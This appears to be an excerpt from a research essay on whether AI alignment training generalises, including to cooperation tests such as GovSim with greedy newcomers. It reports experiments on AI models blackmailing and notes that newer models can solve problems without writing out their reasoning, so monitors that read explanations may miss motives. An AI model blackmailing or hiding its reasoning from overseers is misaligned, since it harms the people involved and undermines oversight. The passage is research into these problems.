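In one experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In tests on smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also made the training carry over better, even though the model never needed the tools.

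Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. The fine-tuning examples alone did not determine which reason for the behavior a model would learn, just as the long gap a driver leaves to the car ahead does not show why the driver leaves it.

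Better explanations have not solved the problem in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who read a model's explanations to judge why it cooperates, as in *CoopEval*, may therefore miss part of the reason.

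Kutasov and colleagues and Lindsey provide only indirect evidence about what happens when the population changes. A greedy newcomer or a lying supplier can put a model in an unfamiliar situation, so training that carries over to new situations should help. But people who adapt to the model will look for the situations where it does worst, while a fixed set of dilemmas doesn't adapt to the model. For example, a model that understands why blackmail is wrong could still accept every seller's first offer.

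Researchers could test the connection cheaply by fine-tuning one model on good behaviour alone and another on the same behaviour with reasons, then putting each in GovSim with a greedy newcomer and, for comparison, with an ordinary one. They could also train the greedy agent against each model before the test. A full ten-generation run of the donor game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $10.21 in 2024, so they could afford far more than 15 runs.
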